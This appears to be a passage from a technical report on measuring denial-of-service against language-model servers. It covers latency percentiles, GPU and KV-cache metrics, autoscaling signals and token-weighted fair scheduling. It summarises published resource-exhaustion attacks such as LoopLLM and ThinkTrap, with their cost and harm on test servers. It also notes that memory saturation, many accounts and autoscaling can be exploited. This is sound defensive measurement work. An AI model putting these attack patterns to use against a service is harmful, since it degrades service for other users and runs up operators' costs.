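Latency is a harder test of denial of service for agents. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that agent runs last from seconds to several hours, with a few far longer than the rest, and that most of the time goes to searches, tools and other steps outside the model. A slow run may therefore have nothing to do with the model server. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) recommends dividing the allowed time among planning, the model, tools, checks and any human approval. An operator could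 then count a run as failed if the whole job is late, but blame the model server only if the model exceeded its share.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) argues that time to first token hardly affects how long an agent takes, because generating the text takes much longer. This is reasonable in normal conditions but wrong during some attacks. Agents wait for a first token in every round, so an attack that adds 30 seconds to each wait adds 15 minutes to a job of 30 rounds. *KAIROS* (2026) proposes judging the service by each agent's throughput over its whole run. This would capture the extra waiting, but an agent stuck in a loop could also have high throughput.

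The limits below are starting points based on this evidence. Nobody has tested them the way Mirkovic and colleagues tested theirs.

| Use | One task | Possible test for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | one reply | speech starts after more than 5 seconds |
| Text chat, little reasoning | one question and answer | first token after more than 10 seconds, or a pause of more than 10 seconds |
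| Text chat, long reasoning | one question and answer | answer starts after more than three times the normal wait for that setting |
| Batch work | the whole job | results arrive after the deadline |
| Agent | the whole job | job is late, and the model took more than three times its normal share of the time |

A request that returns an error, an empty answer or an answer that breaks off early fails in every row.

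### A healthy mean and an unhealthy p99

In a hypothetical example, a chat service under attack receives 1,000 requests in ten minutes. The first token arrives after 0.4 seconds for 985 of them and after 30 seconds for the other 15.

| | Time to first token |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.4 seconds |
| Mean | 0.84 seconds |
| p99 | 30 seconds |

If the operator's only alarm is for a mean latency above 1 second, it does not go off. The 99th-percentile latency (p99) is 30 seconds because the 990th request, counting from the fastest, is one of the slow ones.

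In this example, with the 10-second limit for chat, goodput falls only from 1.67 to 1.64 requests per second, and the failed share is 1.5%. These figures fairly describe the service as a whole, but not necessarily each customer's experience. If all 15 slow requests came from one customer who sent 20 in total, that customer lost three-quarters of their service. A provider with many tenants should therefore calculate the failed share for each of them.

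The p99 can also hide delays that affect fewer than 1% of requests. If only nine requests had been slow, it would have been 0.4 seconds. In one of the tests described next, the mean time to first token was 1.07 seconds but the p99 was only 0.56 seconds, so the slowest 1% of requests must have waited more than 50 seconds on average.

### Attacks on a test server

That result comes from *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, by Wang, Fan and colleagues, who launched several attacks on the same server and recorded the delay to other users. Few papers let readers compare the size of an attack so directly with the harm it does.

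In their first experiment, mentioned earlier, other users' time to first token rose by only 3–5.7% even when 50–75% of requests were hostile. The hostile requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that produces very long answers. The server could work on 16 requests at a time, and each hostile request occupied one place for a long time, but other places kept becoming free for new requests. Wang and colleagues calculate that as long as memory is plentiful, the extra wait does not depend on the length of the hostile answer.

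The main comparison used the same model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. The figures are averages of five runs, and the delays are those ordinary users experienced.

| Attack | Requests | Attacker's cost | Mean time to first token | p99 time to first token | Mean time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 0.15 s | 0.27 s | 35 ms |
| Engorgio | 4,613 | $1.18 | 0.12 s | 0.24 s | 48 ms |
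| ExtendAttack | 529 | $0.92 | 0.85 s | 12 s | 80 ms |
| LoopLLM | 295 | $0.80 | 1.80 s | 58 s | 114 ms |
| The paper's own attack, first version | 180 | $0.75 | 11 s | 400 s | 194 ms |
| The paper's own attack, second version | 73 | $0.42 | 36 s | 409 s | 182 ms |

The attacks in the table that sent more requests and cost more raised the mean time to first token less, so ranking them by requests or cost would reverse their order of harm. Engorgio sent 4,613 requests for $1.18 and left the wait almost unchanged, while 73 requests costing $0.42 raised it from 0.15 to 36 seconds. Part of this pattern may be reverse causation, since a clogged server also answers fewer of the attacker's requests.

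Memory pressure causes most of this delay. While the KV cache has free space, hostile requests mainly slow decoding a little for everyone. Once it is full, the server by default takes waiting requests in order of arrival, so a request that doesn't fit also delays smaller ones behind it that would. The server may also have to redo the work for any requests it removes from the batch. The wait therefore stays nearly flat until memory runs out and then rises steeply. A few dozen requests that hold a lot of memory at the same time can fill it, even though thousands spread over time may never do so.

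This also explains why LoopLLM looked harmless in the first experiment but raised the p99 to 58 seconds in the second. The server removed requests from the batch 1,104 times during LoopLLM's runs in the main comparison, so memory had run out. It removed none during Engorgio's runs.

Output length doesn't reliably predict harm, even though longer answers hold more memory. It does seem to predict harm in the Qwen3-8B table, if spending per request is a rough guide to length. But the same long-output attack did almost nothing in the first experiment, and on Gemma3-12B, another model in the tests, the most harmful attack spent less per request than two milder ones. The number of removals is no better as a measure of harm. On Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM caused 3,414 removals and a mean wait of 3.5 seconds, while the first version of the paper's own attack caused 1,367 removals and a mean wait of 98 seconds.

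Time to first token isn't enough on its own either. Engorgio didn't change it but raised the time per token by more than a third, from 35 to 48 milliseconds. A chat user would hardly notice, because 48 milliseconds per token still gives more than 900 words per minute. Even 182 milliseconds gives about 250 words per minute, roughly as fast as most adults read. But an agent that has to generate thousands of tokens would take five times as long at 182 milliseconds per token as at 35.

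The paper does not report how many users' requests failed by any threshold, so its results are open to the objection that Mirkovic and colleagues raised against older measures. A mean of 36 seconds could come from one request in eleven waiting nearly seven minutes or from most requests waiting about half a minute, and users would experience those attacks very differently. Multiples of the normal wait can also mislead. With longer conversations as the ordinary traffic, the first version of the attack raised Qwen3-8B's mean wait 41-fold, but only to 2.6 seconds, which is about the wait that Tan's participants were content with.

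The numbers may not apply to a large commercial service, for several reasons. The models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the server, vLLM, used its default scheduling. Going from two GPUs to four cut the delay considerably, and with eight an attack of the same strength no longer worked, though the tests don't show what a stronger attack would have done. A limit on length also helped. On Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers ran with a maximum of 8,192 tokens, none of the attacks raised the mean wait above its normal 144 milliseconds.

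The wait also depended heavily on the serving software. On Gemma3-12B, Engorgio had no effect on the wait under vLLM, but under SGLang, another open-source serving program, the mean wait was 201 seconds. SGLang reserves memory for each answer in advance, so it can run out of memory to reserve while much of it is still empty. The finding that attacks with long outputs barely delay other users therefore holds for vLLM with spare memory but is not a general rule.

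### Errors in measuring denial

A common mistake is to report how long the attacker's own requests took. That time reflects how much work the attacker asked for, not whether other users were delayed. A request for 10,000 tokens at 40 milliseconds per token takes nearly seven minutes even on an otherwise idle server. The early sponge-example experiments mostly measured the delay of the attacker's own requests.

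Attack requests can also distort the average latency across all users. If 10% of requests are attacks with 10,000 output tokens each, and the rest have 300, the attacks produce 79% of all tokens. An average delay that weights every token equally mainly reflects the attack requests. Weighting every request equally reduces the distortion, but attack requests still make up 10% of the average.

In a live attack, the operator may not know which requests are hostile. The operator can send ordinary test requests from outside the network on a fixed schedule and measure their latency, since those requests are known to be legitimate. Their text should vary so that the server can't reuse cached work. One request a minute gives 60 measurements an hour, which is enough to notice a serious outage but far too few to estimate p99 latency.

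Leaving timed-out requests out of the measurements makes an attack look milder. Suppose another 40 requests in the invented example got no answer and ended with an error after a minute. If the monitoring software calculates delays only for completed requests, the mean is still 0.84 seconds and the failed share is still 1.5%. With the 40 included, 55 of 1,040 requests failed, or 5.3%, and the p99 is at least 60 seconds.

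Standard tools can produce this error even when used correctly. NVIDIA's program calculates its latency percentiles from valid requests only. It does include errors in the fraction of good requests, so that a server can't improve its score by dropping traffic. Anyone who quotes a p99 from such a tool should also give the error rate.

Requests that are never sent are harder to count. Some test programs keep a fixed number of requests in progress and send a new one only when another finishes, which brings back the slow-client bias. Gaikwad points out that such a test can never show what happens when demand exceeds capacity. Sending requests on a fixed schedule, whether or not earlier ones have finished, avoids the problem. Real users also give up during an attack. In the Wikipedia experiment, people clicked on an average of 10.2 pages without an attack and 6.2 under the most severe one.

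The last error is to mistake a surge of real users for an attack, since latency doesn't show why people are waiting. Wang and colleagues also observed a commercial service without attacking it, and the pauses between pieces of text grew longer as ordinary load increased. When the service was quiet, no pause was longer than 200 milliseconds. At the busiest stage, 56 of about 4 million pauses were longer than a second.

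Mirkovic's corrected percentage assumes that demand would have been normal, so it can mislead when legitimate demand surges. Suppose a service usually handles 1,000 tasks an hour and can handle 1,500 at most. A popular news story brings 3,000. Half of them fail, but the formula gives 1 − 1,500/1,000, or −50%, even though 0% would already mean no denial. A negative result suggests that the extra demand was legitimate, since an attack normally reduces the number of legitimate tasks that succeed. This holds only if S excludes the attacker's requests, which are often valid and may finish on time.

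Comparing accounts gives better evidence of whether the cause is a surge in ordinary use or an attack. A surge usually brings many new users with ordinary requests, while a resource-consumption attack changes the amount of work per request or concentrates it in a few accounts, unless the attacker has created many. A surge and an attack can also happen at once. In tests with recorded traffic patterns, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary requests at busy times had already used up much of the spare memory, so a smaller attack was enough to fill the rest. In that case, the operator may be unable to tell how much of the denial of service the attacker caused, even after measuring it accurately.

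## Measuring GPU utilisation, memory and queues

Latency measures how long users wait, and readings from inside the server help show what they are waiting for. GPU utilisation is probably the best-known of these readings, but it is one of the least useful for this purpose.

### What the standard counter records

NVIDIA's reference page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the last sample period "during which one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and the sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. The command-line tool nvidia-smi reports the same figure, according to PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization* page.

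The counter measures the share of time in which the GPU is running a kernel, not how much of the GPU is working. An A100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, has 108 processing units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). A kernel that runs non-stop on only one of them gives a reading of 100%.

A language-model server reaches such readings easily because it starts a new decode step as soon as the last one ends, while any answer is in progress. In tests by Akamai, one GPU produced 34 tokens per second for a single user and about 1,041 for 64 users. The 34 is exactly the maximum that Akamai calculated from the GPU's memory bandwidth, so it may not be a measurement. Utilisation would probably have been close to 100% in both cases, and would have stayed there with another hundred users in a queue. llm-d's *Workload Autoscaling*, a guide to an open-source system for running models on many servers,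 calls the utilisation counter unreliable for this reason.

A low utilisation reading is more informative than a high one. If requests are waiting while utilisation is near zero, the fault is probably in the gateway, the CPU or a crashed program. *Observability KPI*, a guide to diagnosing slow model servers from a small lab called dielabs, treats utilisation below 30% with slow decoding as a sign that memory bandwidth is the limit. That conflicts with NVIDIA's definition of utilisation, under which a kernel waiting for data from memory still counts as executing.

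NVIDIA's page also defines a "memory" percentage as the share of time the GPU spent reading or writing its memory. It does not measure how full the memory is.

### Finer measures of GPU activity

NVIDIA's monitoring software can record what different parts of the GPU are doing. The definitions below come from NVIDIA's *Profiling*, except the last row, a ratio that operators calculate themselves.

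| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SM activity | Share of time an SM has at least one group of threads, averaged over all SMs | Threads waiting for memory count as active |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the matrix-arithmetic units are working | 20% could mean a fifth of the units all the time, or all of them a fifth of the time |
| Memory bandwidth in use | Share of cycles in which data moves to or from GPU memory | The practical maximum is about 80%, so 75% is nearly full |
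| Share of peak arithmetic | Operations per second ÷ the GPU's maximum | Low during decode even on a healthy server |

NVIDIA considers SM activity of at least 80% necessary but not sufficient for effective use of a GPU. Activity below 50% probably means the GPU is being used ineffectively.

These measures can differ widely at the same moment. When NVIDIA ran an artificial load of pure matrix arithmetic on an A100, the compute engines were active about 97% of the time and the tensor units about 93%, while memory bandwidth in use was 0%. Decode for one user is nearly the opposite, with heavy use of memory bandwidth and little arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, has 7.61 billion parameters, or about 15.2 GB of weights at two bytes each. An A100 with a bandwidth of 1,555 GB per second can read those weights about 102 times a second, so at one read per token it can generate at most 102 tokens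 per second for one user. That requires about 1.6 trillion operations per second, or 0.6% of the 253 trillion that NVIDIA's artificial load achieved. *LLMVisor* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar measured figure of 0.4% for a 6-billion-parameter model serving one request at a time on an A100.

SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* recommends bandwidth as the more accurate measure of efficiency during decode. Two popular serving programs can supply the numbers if the operator enables the feature. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists a counter for estimated operations per GPU, and SGLang's *production metrics* adds estimated bytes read and written. Because these are estimates, it's sensible to compare them with NVIDIA's hardware readings before relying on them.

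During an attack, the finer measures help identify what kind of work is arriving. Many long new prompts should raise tensor activity, because prefill is mostly arithmetic, while many long answers should keep memory bandwidth use high and tensor activity fairly low. Neither pattern shows that anyone is waiting, since operators want their GPUs to be busy in normal operation too.

The readings are averages, by default over one second, and they also have gaps. Some older GPUs cannot record every measure at once, so the software alternates between measures and may return zeros if someone requests readings too often. It returns blanks while another NVIDIA profiling tool controls the counters. A zero during an attack therefore does not always mean that the GPU stopped.

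### Memory, queues and evictions

With common serving programs, GPU memory usage is a nearly useless measure of whether a server is full. vLLM, for example, reserves a fixed fraction of the GPU's memory when it starts, so with a setting of 90%, the GPU looks about 90% full before any requests arrive. Google Cloud's *Best practices for autoscaling large language model (LLM) inference workloads with GPUs* warns that this reading does not fall when traffic does.

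An operator needs to know how much of the reserved space is occupied, which vLLM reports as the fraction of KV-cache blocks in use. It also reports the number of requests running, the number waiting, and the cumulative number of preemptions, in which the server removes a started request from the batch to free memory. According to vLLM's *Metrics*, a preempted request later restarts its prefill but reuses the tokens it had already generated.

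These readings make most sense together:

- Occupancy of 95% with nobody waiting is just a well-used server.
- A queue with the cache half empty suggests some other limit, such as a cap on the number of requests in a batch.
- Occupancy near 100%, a growing queue and new evictions mean that the server has run out of memory for the work it has accepted.

The length of a queue does not show how long it will take to clear, because ten waiting requests might be short questions or book-length documents. Dividing the number of requests ahead by the number the server admits per second gives a rough estimate of the wait. The eviction total is useful only as an increase per minute, and it resets to zero when the server restarts. vLLM's manual is inconsistent about how to count the time an evicted request loses. It defines queue time as running until the server last admitted the request, but elsewhere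 it counts an eviction during decode as part of decode time. Total request time avoids this problem because it includes the lost time under either definition.

Periodic readings can miss short bursts. vLLM logs its main figures every five seconds and dielabs collects them every 15 seconds, so a queue can form and clear between readings. Records of each request's queue time would still include the delay.

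### How much memory a prompt takes

For a single token, the cache formula given earlier becomes:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Qwen, the team at Alibaba that makes Qwen2.5-7B, lists 28 layers and 4 key-value heads on the model's official page. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives a hidden size of 3,584 and 28 attention heads, so each head has a dimension of 3,584 ÷ 28 = 128. The numbers are in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes. The result is

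2 × 28 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 57,344 bytes

or about 57 KB per token. A prompt of 4,000 tokens is about 16 KB of English text, and its cache takes up about 229 MB, more than 14,000 times as much.

The number of heads in this formula is the number of key-value heads, because the cache stores only keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B has 4 key-value heads and 28 query heads, so using 28 would make the answer seven times too large. The formula also needs adjusting for models that compress their keys and values, and for servers that store each number in one byte instead of two.

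### Akamai's overloaded server

Akamai's test, mentioned earlier, ran the Instruct version of this model under vLLM on an RTX 4000 Ada, a modest GPU by data-centre standards, with 20 GB of memory. After loading the model, the card had room for about 38,800 tokens of cache, or 2.2 GB by the formula. That is plausible, since the weights take up about 15 GB and the server needs some working space.

The idle server took about 250 milliseconds to return the first token for a single prompt. Akamai then simulated 32 users each sending a 4,000-token prompt at the same time. These prompts needed 128,000 tokens of cache, 3.3 times what the GPU could hold. In theory, nine of them fit at once, and the first nine or so requests started within a few seconds. For later requests, the time to first token rose to 10, 20 and 30 seconds and levelled off at around 55 seconds, about 220 times the wait on the idle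 server. If 23 requests had to queue and the last started after 55 seconds, the server was admitting one about every 2.4 seconds.

The server returned the normal success code for every request, so an alarm based on error rates would not have gone off. Monitoring occupancy and the number of waiting requests would have revealed the problem within seconds. Akamai's remedy was to cap the number of requests the server admits, which the later section on limits covers.

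Akamai sells hosting, and the article ends by inviting readers to sign up, but the result doesn't make its product look especially good. A bigger problem is that the test covered only one model on one GPU. Akamai doesn't give the length of the answers or the number of runs, and its account is inconsistent, since it also says that every request after the ninth waited more than a minute. With other answer lengths, the delay could easily be half or twice as long. The memory shortage is much more certain, because anyone can check it by multiplication.

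### Dividing a shared GPU among tenants

When the cache is full, the readings described so far don't show whose requests are filling it. NVIDIA's readings are totals for the hardware, and vLLM labels its readings by model, not by customer. To find out, the provider has to match its records of individual requests with the accounts in the gateway's log, then choose a rule for dividing shared work between those accounts.

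Splitting the hardware is one way to avoid the choice. Some NVIDIA GPUs can run as up to seven separate partitions, each with its own readings. But every partition needs its own copy of the model, and a seventh of an 80 GB GPU is about 11 GB, too little for the 15 GB of weights in Qwen2.5-7B. Partitioning also loses most of the benefit of batching. In *JouleShare*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that serving eight requests together took 77% less energy than serving them one at a time.

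That saving makes it hard to divide GPU time between requests. Suppose request A would take 10 seconds of GPU time alone and request B would take 4, but together they take 11. Assigning each request the time it would take alone gives a total of 14 seconds. Assigning each only the time it adds to the other gives A 7 seconds and B 1, which leaves 3 seconds unassigned. The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, averages the time each request adds over the possible orders of arrival. A adds 10 seconds if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its share is 8.5. B adds 4 or 1, so its share is 2.5, and the two shares add up to the 11 seconds used.

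Luo and colleagues measured Shapley values for energy on real GPUs. For each group of eight requests, they ran all 255 combinations and recorded the energy used above the GPU's idle level. Then they checked how well simpler rules matched the Shapley values.

| Rule | Energy charged to the wrong requests, fixed batches | The same, continuous batching |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to tokens | 22% | 23% |
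| In proportion to energy when run alone | 8% | 10% |
| A trained estimate from input and output tokens | 6% | 9% |

Counting tokens is simple, and customers can check it. It also worked fairly well for ordinary chat, where requests were similar. It did badly when long and short requests shared a batch, as happens in many attacks. In the worst case, token counting assigned 70% of the bill to a request with an 8,254-token prompt, while the Shapley value assigned it only 27%. The GPU processes many prompt tokens at a time, so each one takes much less energy than an output token. A provider that counts all tokens equally will therefore overstate the harm from long prompts and understate the harm from long answers.

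Dividing energy among requests in proportion to what each would use alone is more accurate, but a live service can't run every request twice. The trained estimate is practical because it needs only token counts. In groups of 16 on a different GPU, its error was higher, at 10% for fixed batches and 14% for continuous batching, but still about half the error of token counting or less. All the answers in these tests had at most 512 tokens, so the estimate's accuracy is unknown for an attack with 10,000-token answers.

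Jin and colleagues divide GPU time instead of energy. They predict the length of each step as

T = β + a₁Σp + a₂Σc + a₃Σp² + a₄n

where p is the number of tokens a request processes in the step, c the number of cached tokens it reads, and n the number of requests. The sums run over the whole batch, and β is the fixed cost of each step, mainly reading the weights. The provider finds β and the other coefficients from short test runs. Each request then pays for its own terms. The calculation takes microseconds, so a server can do it while scheduling requests.

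For decode, the 99th-percentile error in predicted step time averaged 10%, compared with 44% for token counting. The method was usually better for prefill too, but with an 8-billion-parameter model on a single H100 its 99th-percentile error was 92%, compared with 79% for token counting. These tests compare the predicted and actual time for the whole step, so they don't establish that the method divides that time correctly among requests. The paper also gives no rule for dividing β, which matters a lot when the batch is small and reading weights takes up most of the step.

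None of these rules directly accounts for how much a request keeps other users' requests out of memory, which caused most of the harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A provider can measure this by multiplying the memory each request holds by how long it holds it. *Continuum* (2025), a system that decides how long to keep an AI agent's cache between rounds, similarly treats occupied memory as a loss to other requests that could have used it.

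Suppose two tenants share Akamai's GPU for a minute. Tenant A sends 60 requests of 500 tokens, each lasting 5 seconds. Tenant B sends 6 requests of 5,000 tokens, each lasting 40 seconds. For simplicity, each request holds its full cache throughout.

| Way of dividing use | Tenant A | Tenant B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 91% | 9% |
| Tokens | 50% | 50% |
| Memory × time | 11% | 89% |

B also occupies just over half of the whole cache on average. If new requests can't get in, B is clearly the one to investigate, though counting requests would suggest A.

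The weakness of this measure is that a request's time in memory depends on the other requests on the server. When an attack slows the server, innocent tenants' requests stay in memory longer and their shares grow. Counting decode steps instead of seconds avoids this, and gives the total cached tokens read during decode, as in the earlier comparison of an ordinary and a heavy request. A provider investigating an attack should probably calculate both GPU time and memory use for each tenant, since an attacker can use a lot of one and little of the other.

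### Which readings should trigger extra capacity

Many services add servers automatically when some metric passes a threshold. During an attack, the choice of metric determines when the service adds servers and how much the operator pays for them.

In *Save on GPUs* (Pendleton and Oliveira, 2024), Google compared GPU utilisation, batch size and queue size as signals for when to add servers. It ran Llama 2 7B on L4 GPUs and sent the same traffic in each test, with requests of varying sizes. Depending on the test, the system added servers when GPU utilisation passed 85%, when the batch passed 35 requests, or when the queue passed 10. Utilisation kept rising even while the time per token was falling, so the system added servers it didn't need. Batch size and queue size both followed latency closely.

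In a second experiment, the load needed about 10 servers until Pendleton and Oliveira increased it by 150%. The mean time per token stayed below about 0.4 seconds with a threshold of 25 waiting requests, and at or near 0.3 seconds with a threshold of 50 requests in the batch. This measure divides prefill and decode time by the number of output tokens, so it leaves out time spent in the queue. That is an odd omission in a test of queue-based scaling, and it means the results don't show how long users waited for an answer to begin.

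Google Cloud now recommends queue size for getting the most work from each GPU, starting with a threshold of 3 to 5 requests and raising it until latency reaches the acceptable level. For lower latency, it recommends batch size, with a threshold slightly below the largest batch the server reaches in testing. It advises against relying on GPU utilisation in either case. Alibaba Cloud's *Configure auto scaling for standalone or distributed LLM inference services* also calls utilisation misleading, and uses queue depth and cache occupancy. NVIDIA's *Managing First-Response Latency Beyond Aggregate GPU Utilization Metrics*, a promotional page, warns that utilisation alone hides the wait for a first response.

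Google's autoscaling advice suits ordinary growth, but attacks need more caution. Google says one advantage of queue size is that it doesn't depend on the size of the requests. With hostile traffic this is a drawback, because five enormous requests can do more harm than fifty small ones before the queue reaches its threshold. Cache occupancy would give an earlier warning. Whichever metric the operator picks, autoscaling will add GPUs for an attacker's requests as well as for customers' requests, so a denial-of-service attack can become a denial-of-wallet attack, which runs up the operator's bill.

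### Telling an attack from other causes

A full cache and a long queue can have several causes. To help distinguish them, operators can calculate the cache held per running request (occupancy × total cache ÷ requests running). If Akamai's cache were 90% full with 64 requests running, each would hold about 550 tokens on average. With eight running, each would hold about 4,400. A figure well above normal suggests an attack, since a rise in popularity usually brings requests of ordinary size.

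| Reading | Attack | Popularity | Bad configuration | Hardware fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving | little change | large rise | little change | little change |
| Cache per running request | high | normal | normal | normal |
| Cache occupancy | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% at ordinary load, or a queue while space is free | normal, or higher because requests take longer |
| Evictions | often many | some at the peak | many at ordinary load | usually few |
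| Accounts using most memory | a few | many | the usual ones | the usual ones |
| Servers affected | those receiving the attack | most | those with the same settings | often just one |
| Tokens per second at the same load | normal | normal | lower after a change | lower, often with a high temperature |

These patterns are typical but have exceptions. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* connects frequent evictions with settings that reserve too little memory for the cache or allow too many requests into a batch. If the trouble began straight after someone changed those settings, undoing the change is a quick way to test whether they are the cause. For hardware problems, GigaGPU's *Monitoring an AI Inference Server* recommends watching the counter that records why a GPU has slowed down, usually because of heat or power limits. dielabs reports that heat begins to slow one consumer card at 83°C.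 A healthy GPU under heavy load can also reach its power limit, so it helps to compare it with identical machines under the same load.

Attack and popularity are the hardest causes to tell apart. A customer who launches a tool for reading long contracts can produce every reading in the attack column. If the requests are identical, the GPU readings will be too, so the provider may have to ask the customer what the requests are for.

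## Counting tokens as a measure of work

Unlike GPU readings, token counts are recorded for each request. The provider has them in its server logs, and the business renting the model sees them in the response and on its bill, so the two can compare figures after an attack.

A plain token count treats all tokens as equal, even though some take more work to process than others. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, dividing energy use among requests by plain token count assigned more than a fifth of the energy to the wrong requests. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) describes a token's cost as "not a fixed scalar", since it depends on the stage of processing, the length of the text, the other requests in the batch and whether the text is already in the server's cache. Counting each kind of token separately captures much of this variation, but not the effect of the other requests.

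### The kinds of token

| What to count | Work for the server | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | Prefill, with many tokens processed at once | Counting it as equal to output |
| Cached input | Almost no prefill, but memory and repeated reading during decode | Treating it as free |
| Visible output | One decode step per token | Estimating it from the number of characters |
| Reasoning tokens | The same as visible output | Leaving them out because users don't see them |
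| Images and audio | Conversion into tokens by an extra network, then prefill | Estimating them from file size |
| An agent's own calls | All of the above, again for every call | Counting only the user's original request |

Cached input tokens are probably the easiest to misjudge. Providers usually charge less for them because the server skips most of the prefill. But while the request runs, cached input takes up as much GPU memory as fresh input, and the GPU reads it again for every output token. An attacker can therefore fill a server's memory about as well with cached prompts of 100,000 tokens as with fresh ones, unless several requests share the same text and the server keeps only one copy.

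The number of tokens an image produces depends on its dimensions. A model that turns each square of 28 by 28 pixels into one token makes about 1,300 tokens from an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, however small the file is. Audio usually adds tokens in proportion to its duration, including any silence.

The distinction between fresh and cached input matters much more for agents. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 2,000 tokens to its history in each round. Over 30 rounds, it sends 1.17 million input tokens, because every call resends the whole history. Only 68,000 of them are new. If the server caches the rest, a plain count of input tokens overstates the prefill work about 17-fold.

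Some providers' usage records include cached tokens in the input total and reasoning tokens in the output total, while others list them separately. Anyone who adds up all the fields without checking may count the same tokens twice.

### Choosing the weights

A weighted count multiplies each kind of token by its relative cost and adds up the results. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, use a version with two kinds:

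W = w_p × n_p + w_q × n_q

Here n_p is the number of input tokens, n_q is the number of output tokens, and w_p and w_q are their weights. An operator can add weighted terms for cached input, images or anything else. Sheng and colleagues also considered counting unweighted tokens or arithmetic operations, but found both inaccurate because neither reflects the difference between prefill and decode.

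The simplest weights come from a price list, and OpenAI's price list inspired the formula. If a provider charges $1 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.25 for cached input and $4 for output, the weights are 1, 0.25 and 4. These weights are exactly right for a business that pays by the token, because W is proportional to its bill. They are only a rough guide to the provider's load, since prices also reflect competition and profit margins.

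A provider can instead measure how much GPU time an extra token takes. It runs the server at its usual load, lengthens the prompts while keeping the answers the same, and divides the extra GPU time by the number of extra tokens. It then repeats the test with longer answers and the same prompts. The LMSYS tests described earlier give a rough example, because they ran prefill and decode on separate servers. The input rate was 52,300 and the output rate was 22,300, so an output token took about 2.3 times as much server time as an input token.

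That ratio applies only to one model, one kind of hardware and one level of load. According to Akamai's figures, its GPU produced about 30 times as many tokens per second for 64 users as for one, so the GPU time per output token fell by the same factor. Weights measured on an idle server would greatly exaggerate the GPU time needed for output on a busy one.

To see what the weights change, compare two invented requests with the same number of tokens:

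| | Long prompt, short answer | Short prompt, long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 10,000 | 100 |
| Output tokens | 100 | 10,000 |
| Plain count | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| Count with price weights (1 and 4) | 10,400 | 40,100 |
| Count with GPU-time weights (1 and 2.3) | 10,230 | 23,100 |
| Cached tokens read during decode | 1 million | 51 million |

Both weighted counts rank the long answer as more work, but they miss most of the difference in memory use. At 40 milliseconds per token, the first request holds its memory for about 4 seconds and the second for nearly 7 minutes. No choice of w_p and w_q can fix this in general, because the memory term multiplies input by output.

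Sheng and colleagues allow for other cost functions, as long as the cost rises with both input and output. An operator could therefore use

W = w_p × n_p + w_q × n_q + w_m × (n_p × n_q + n_q(n_q − 1)/2)

where the last bracket is the earlier formula for cached tokens read during decode. Jin and colleagues' formula for the length of a decode step includes a coefficient for exactly this kind of reading, so it could supply w_m. The price is a count that customers will find harder to check.

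### The Virtual Token Counter

Sheng and colleagues designed their weighted count for a scheduler, the program that determines which request a busy server processes next. Most servers at the time processed requests in order of arrival, so one customer who sent many requests could delay everyone else. Providers often responded by limiting each customer's requests per minute. These limits protect other customers but also reject requests when the GPUs are idle.

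The Virtual Token Counter (VTC) works like this:

1. The server keeps a running weighted count for each customer.
2. When the batch has room, the server finds the customer with the lowest count among those with requests waiting, and admits that customer's oldest request.
3. It immediately adds the weighted input tokens to that customer's count.
4. After every decode step, it adds the weight of one output token for each request the customer has running.
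5. When a customer with nothing in the queue sends a new request, the server raises that customer's count to at least the lowest among the customers already waiting.

Step 4 means the server doesn't need to know in advance how long an answer will be. Step 5 stops customers from saving up credit. Without it, someone who had been away for a week could return with a very low count and monopolize the server.

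Suppose one customer sends the ordinary requests from earlier in this report, each with 1,000 input and 300 output tokens, and another sends the heavy ones, each with 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens. With price weights, an ordinary request adds 2,200 to the count and a heavy one adds 140,000. If both customers always have requests waiting, the server will take about 64 ordinary requests for every heavy one.

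Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how unfair the scheduler can be. For any two customers who both have requests waiting throughout some period, the difference in the service they receive is at most

2 × max(w_p × L, w_q × M)

where L is the longest input allowed and M is the number of tokens that fit in a running batch. The limit stays the same however long the period lasts. They also proved that any scheduler that never interrupts requests, and never leaves usable memory idle, can produce a difference of at least w_q × M. VTC's guarantee is therefore normally within a factor of two of the best possible.

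The permitted difference can still be large on a large server, though. The eight-GPU server in the earlier example has room for about 1.5 million tokens, so with an output weight of 4 the permitted difference is about 12 million. That equals roughly 5,500 ordinary requests, or at least half a minute of the whole server's work.

VTC has other weaknesses during an attack. It divides the server among accounts, so an attacker with 99 accounts can get 99 shares while an honest customer gets one. It also doesn't interrupt running requests, so those admitted while the server was quiet hold their memory until they finish. A huge request that doesn't fit in memory can also delay small ones, as it can in vLLM's default queue.

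In *ThinkTrap*, Li and colleagues tested a scheduler based on VTC against attack requests that produced very long answers. They sent ten attack requests per minute to a 70-billion-parameter model running on eight Ascend 910B accelerators. When the defence was a filter for repetitive text, the service collapsed after only a few dozen requests. The scheduler kept the service running, but unlike VTC, it interrupted each request once it had used a fixed allowance, such as 1,024 tokens, and sent it to the back of the queue. These interruptions may explain much of the success, so the result is weaker evidence for the original VTC. The interruptions also slowed legitimate requests for long answers, and Li and colleagues expect the defence to struggle against several attackers at once.

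Later work has mostly questioned whether tokens are the right thing to share. *Equinox* (2025) argues that scheduling by token count can be unfair even when customers use the same number of tokens, for example when one sends many short requests. It replaces the single counter with one that tracks what the customer gets, combining weighted tokens with delay, and another that tracks GPU utilisation and throughput. Both counters rely on predictions, which an attacker may be able to make inaccurate by sending unusual requests.

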